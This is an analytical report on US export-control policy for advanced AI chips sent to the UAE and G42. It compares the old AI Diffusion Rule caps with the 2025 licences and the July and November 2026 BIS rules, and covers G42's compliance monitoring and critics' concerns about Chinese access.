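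The new rule matters to G42 mainly because it restricts rented computing power. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This left the gap that Gallagher described in his letter about G42. Sellers now need a licence to supply any data centre that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. That threshold is only about 760 H100s, and BIS counts linked data centres together towards it. The rule exempts ordinary recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use.

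The control applies worldwide, including in the UAE, and BIS had already said in July that approved Emirati companies remain subject to restrictions of this type. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold must obtain a licence by mid-February 2027 to continue.

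## What G42 received in place of the caps

In Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025, the day companies would have had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, President Trump and the UAE's president announced its replacement, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. Its main project was a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus that G42 would build, starting with one gigawatt. A few months earlier, G42 executives had privately told CSIS that 5 gigawatts was their eventual goal for the whole country.

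### What the governments published

G42 would build the campus, but most of the computing power was meant for others. According to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus would reserve its computing power for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said American companies would operate the data centres. This arrangement resembled universal VEU status under the old rule, but without the 7% limit.

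In return, the UAE promised to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). The UAE also agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones. The AI Diffusion Rule had required security measures and government assurances, but no investment.

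The published text of the agreement, the US Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is a few paragraphs long. It does not specify a number of chips or a timetable for licences, and leaves the details to a working group. The old rule, by contrast, specified G42's limit for every quarter until 2027.

### The reported quota

The chip numbers come from anonymous sources who described a draft. *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips*, by Freifeld for Reuters, reported that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year from 2025 until at least 2027, and possibly until 2030. G42 would get a fifth of them (100,000 a year), and American companies would get the rest. For every data centre G42 built in the UAE, it would have to build a similar one in the United States. The negotiators had not yet defined an "advanced" chip,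 and one source said opposition was growing inside the US government.

Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein (2025) reported the same quota in Bloomberg's *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*. Their sources put G42's share at 1 million to 1.5 million H100 equivalents over the life of the deal, about four times what the old rule would have allowed it.

That range looks right if the chips were GB300s. Harithas's figure of 13,000 GB300s for the UAE's whole allocation implies 60,800 TPP per chip, or 3.8 times an H100. This ratio is based on the GB300's fastest low-precision arithmetic, so it overstates the chip's advantage for some work. At that ratio, 100,000 GB300s a year for three years would give G42 about 1.15 million H100 equivalents.

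The "four times" figure compares G42's share with the limit under national VEU status, which would have let G42 own up to 320,000 H100 equivalents in 2027. Freifeld gives a similar multiple but compares G42's share with what was available to the UAE as a whole. This is probably a mix-up, since G42's share would have been over 20 times the country allocation. G42 had never obtained national VEU status, so under the draft it would have received several times more than a limit it might not have qualified for.

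Neither government has published the quota, though some later articles treat it as settled. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, for example, describes the partnership as permitting up to 500,000 chips a year. The licences that followed covered far fewer chips.

### The licences of 2025

Microsoft was the first to get licences. In September 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, which Microsoft planned to ship as GB300s. That is about 19,000 H100 equivalents, or 38% of the old country allocation. With the chips from the Biden years, Microsoft had about 26,000 H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of what its three planned sites could hold. Brad Smith told Semafor that the company had been close to running out of computing power in the UAE, and said, "Thank goodness our license applications were approved when they were" (*Microsoft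 says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*, 2025).

G42 was still waiting for approval in October, when Bloomberg reported that Washington had approved further exports to the UAE, but only for American companies such as Oracle, after the UAE agreed to make matching investments in the United States. G42 responded that it could safely own the chips as well as house them. A spokesperson told Semafor that it had built its security to "meet and exceed license conditions". This was awkward for G42, because it had already made most of the improvements it could offer. It was also building computing capacity in the United States and developing relationships with other American chipmakers, including AMD, Qualcomm and Cerebras.

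It is hard to tell how much of the delay was about security. Rachel Ziemba, a risk analyst in New York, suggested that the administration might have lacked "bandwidth". The Commerce Department reportedly also held back approvals to press the UAE over its investment pledges, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*. If so, better security at its data centres would not have been enough for G42 to get the chips.

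In November, the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS would monitor.

The table compares these approvals with the old caps, at 15,800 TPP per H100, 4,992 per A100 and 60,800 per GB300.

| Limit or approval | Who could use it | H100 equivalents |
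|---|---|---|
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | Buyers across the UAE | 50,000 |
| National VEU limit, end of 2025 | G42, if BIS approved it | 100,000 |
| National VEU limit, end of 2026 | G42, if BIS approved it | 270,000 |
| National VEU limit, 2027 | G42, if BIS approved it | 320,000 |
| Draft quota, 2025 to 2027 | G42 | About 1.15 million |
| Licences of September 2025 | Microsoft | About 19,000 |
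| Approval of November 2025 | G42 | Up to about 135,000 |

G42's approval was therefore for 2.7 times the old allocation for the whole country. But it was only about a third more than G42 could have owned with national VEU status at the end of 2025, and half of what it could have owned a year later. Until July 2026, G42 did better than it would have under the old rule without VEU status, and about as well as it might have with it.

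### The Regulated Technology Environment

G42 runs the chips under a set of security and compliance controls that it calls its Regulated Technology Environment and developed with guidance from the U.S. and UAE governments. Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, promised regular audits, third-party checks and oversight by both governments. G42 (2025) announced that these controls would govern the chips approved in November.

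Much of what G42 lists under this name, such as staff screening and the separation of regulated hardware, was already in place when CSIS visited in 2024. It also largely overlaps with the conditions for national VEU status.

G42 also announced plans for a "common operating picture", which would continuously show where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. It intends to add cryptographic tracking of the work the chips do, which could help detect remote access that location checks cannot. TNW reported that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that the system would let American officials check G42's sites for breaches of export rules.

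The monitoring was not yet fully in place. After the two governments met on 26 March, the State Department described the Regulated Technology Environment as "already operational" but wrote that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). Most of the public evidence about both systems comes from G42 and the two governments, which all want the arrangement to succeed.

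### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4 and added it to A:5, which includes many longstanding American allies. Its announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), presented the change as recognition of the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. BIS added that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investments.

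The move to A:5 did not itself give G42 any chips. BIS kept the licence requirement for advanced chips in the UAE and exempted only certain recipients:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42, including its subsidiary G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

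A shipment qualifies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, corrects press reports that the rule made chips licence-free for the whole country. The list does not name Khazna, G42's data-centre business, and BIS automatically covered subsidiaries only for the American companies. Khazna can presumably still house chips for approved recipients, but on a plain reading it would need a licence to receive and use its own.

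The rule sets no limit on quantity for G42 and Core42 and imposes no security or reporting conditions on them, although the general restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply. The approval covers only advanced computing items. Unlike the eight American companies, G42 and Core42 cannot use Strategic Trade Authorization, an exception that lets approved buyers receive other sensitive goods without a licence, such as thermal cameras for guarding data centres.

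Their approval expires automatically on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS said that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to keep their status. The commerce secretary would have 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the national security adviser. If the secretary refused, they would need licences again.

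The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that BIS did not define "become US companies". The phrase could mean incorporation in the United States, a headquarters there, majority American ownership or some combination. Meeting the condition also may not be enough by itself, because the text that sets the expiry date makes no exception for companies that have become American. G42 would be safest with a written notice from BIS before April.

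### American ownership

G42 seems to take majority American ownership most seriously of the possible interpretations. Emirati officials reportedly promised that G42 would become a US company "mostly owned by U.S. investors", according to Just Security. In July the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026).

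In September, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies and were also considering a new company based in the United States. According to TNW's account of the story, G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment. A sale would be a much bigger step than Microsoft's investment because it could take control of G42 away from Sheikh Tahnoon.

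American ownership would probably make G42's access to advanced chips more secure, but that access would still depend on the US government. Even American companies need a licence to receive advanced chips in the UAE unless BIS has put them on its list, and BIS can change the list. TNW therefore goes too far when it argues that American ownership would turn G42's temporary permission into a "property right".

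### The campus in late 2026

The campus's first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, which G42 is building for OpenAI with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. It accounts for a fifth of the planned campus and will use GB300s, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*.

G42 planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. Peng Xiao said in January that the first chip deliveries would bring this phase online. But Just Security estimates that 35,000 GB300s fill about 100 megawatts, so G42's November approval would cover only half of the phase. The remaining chips would have to come from its American partners or from purchases under the July rule. At the same power per chip, the draft quota of 500,000 chips a year would have filled about 4.3 gigawatts in three years, close to the size of the whole campus.

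Before July only a "first batch" of chips had reached G42, and Just Security found no figure for its size. In the war, Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened Stargate UAE in a video. Satellite images suggested that construction was continuing, but Just Security thought the war had almost certainly slowed it. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still reported that the first 200 megawatts were expected to operate in 2026.

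The war may also limit G42's demand for chips. Just Security modelled a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and annual war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending. Under those assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. American permission might no longer be the main constraint on G42's growth, for the first time since 2023.

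### The risk of Chinese access

Critics objected to the bilateral approach from the start. In May 2025, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for "verifiable guardrails" before any deal with G42 went ahead.

The July rule strengthened this objection. The US government had used export licences to restrict Chinese customers' remote access to chips in the UAE, and Just Security pointed out that those restrictions would not cover chips that no longer needed a licence. Just Security also warned that the government would have less visibility into Emirati data centres and less authority to protect the model weights stored there.

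BIS has since answered part of this criticism with its November 2026 rule on remote access, which restricts large-scale rentals by Chinese companies, including in the UAE. But the rule does not restore the security and reporting conditions that came with G42's November 2025 approval. G42 still has a strong reason to keep its safeguards because it needs BIS's goodwill before April. That incentive will weaken if G42 obtains permanent status.

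Senator Elizabeth Warren raised a broader objection in an August letter to Lutnick, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The UAE belongs to none of the four international groups that coordinate export controls and has long been a transit point for smuggled technology. Warren cited a Politico report that the White House had overruled warnings from career staff. She also cited a Wall Street Journal report that intercepted communications showed China planned to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology.

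The point about the four groups is correct, but it matters more for military goods than for G42's chips. BIS gave G42 access by naming it on a list, which it could have done without moving the UAE to A:5. Warren also wrote that G42 would receive "other sensitive U.S. technology" without licences, which the rule does not allow. The intelligence report is more worrying. It concerns China's intentions rather than a known diversion, but it goes beyond the affiliations in Gallagher's 2024 letter.

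BIS's defence in the July rule was that the UAE is a regional leader in export controls and that BIS keeps its own officer there to help monitor sensitive trade. This offers some reassurance about smuggling, but much less about a Chinese customer renting chips over the internet. Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's interim chief executive, addressed that problem more directly when G42 announced its monitoring plans, saying that trust and verification must be "engineered directly into the compute layer". Whether the monitoring system answers the critics depends on G42 finishing it and giving American officials real access to it.

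### The Trump family's crypto business

Warren also objects to a financial deal. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, entities linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). The purchase became public only a year later.

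In the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), Warren called the July decision a "corrupt deal" and said Trump had made $263 million in connection with the purchase. She also objected to the treatment of MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also leads. Unlike G42, MGX still needs licences, but BIS had written that it intended to "favorably review" applications involving the company.

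Helberg had answered a similar accusation from Democrats at the February hearing. He said they were wrong to assume that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, because the administration wanted to export AI chips anyway. He added that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its Chinese ties.

The November 2025 approval fits Helberg's account fairly well, since Humain received the same number of chips on the same day. The July rule is harder to judge because Saudi Arabia received nothing comparable, but the UAE had also vocally supported the war with Iran, which gave the administration a separate reason to reward it. No investigation has found improper conduct. Warren has asked the Commerce Department for any analysis it did before the July decision, including any assessment of the risk that China's military or intelligence agencies could use G42's chips.
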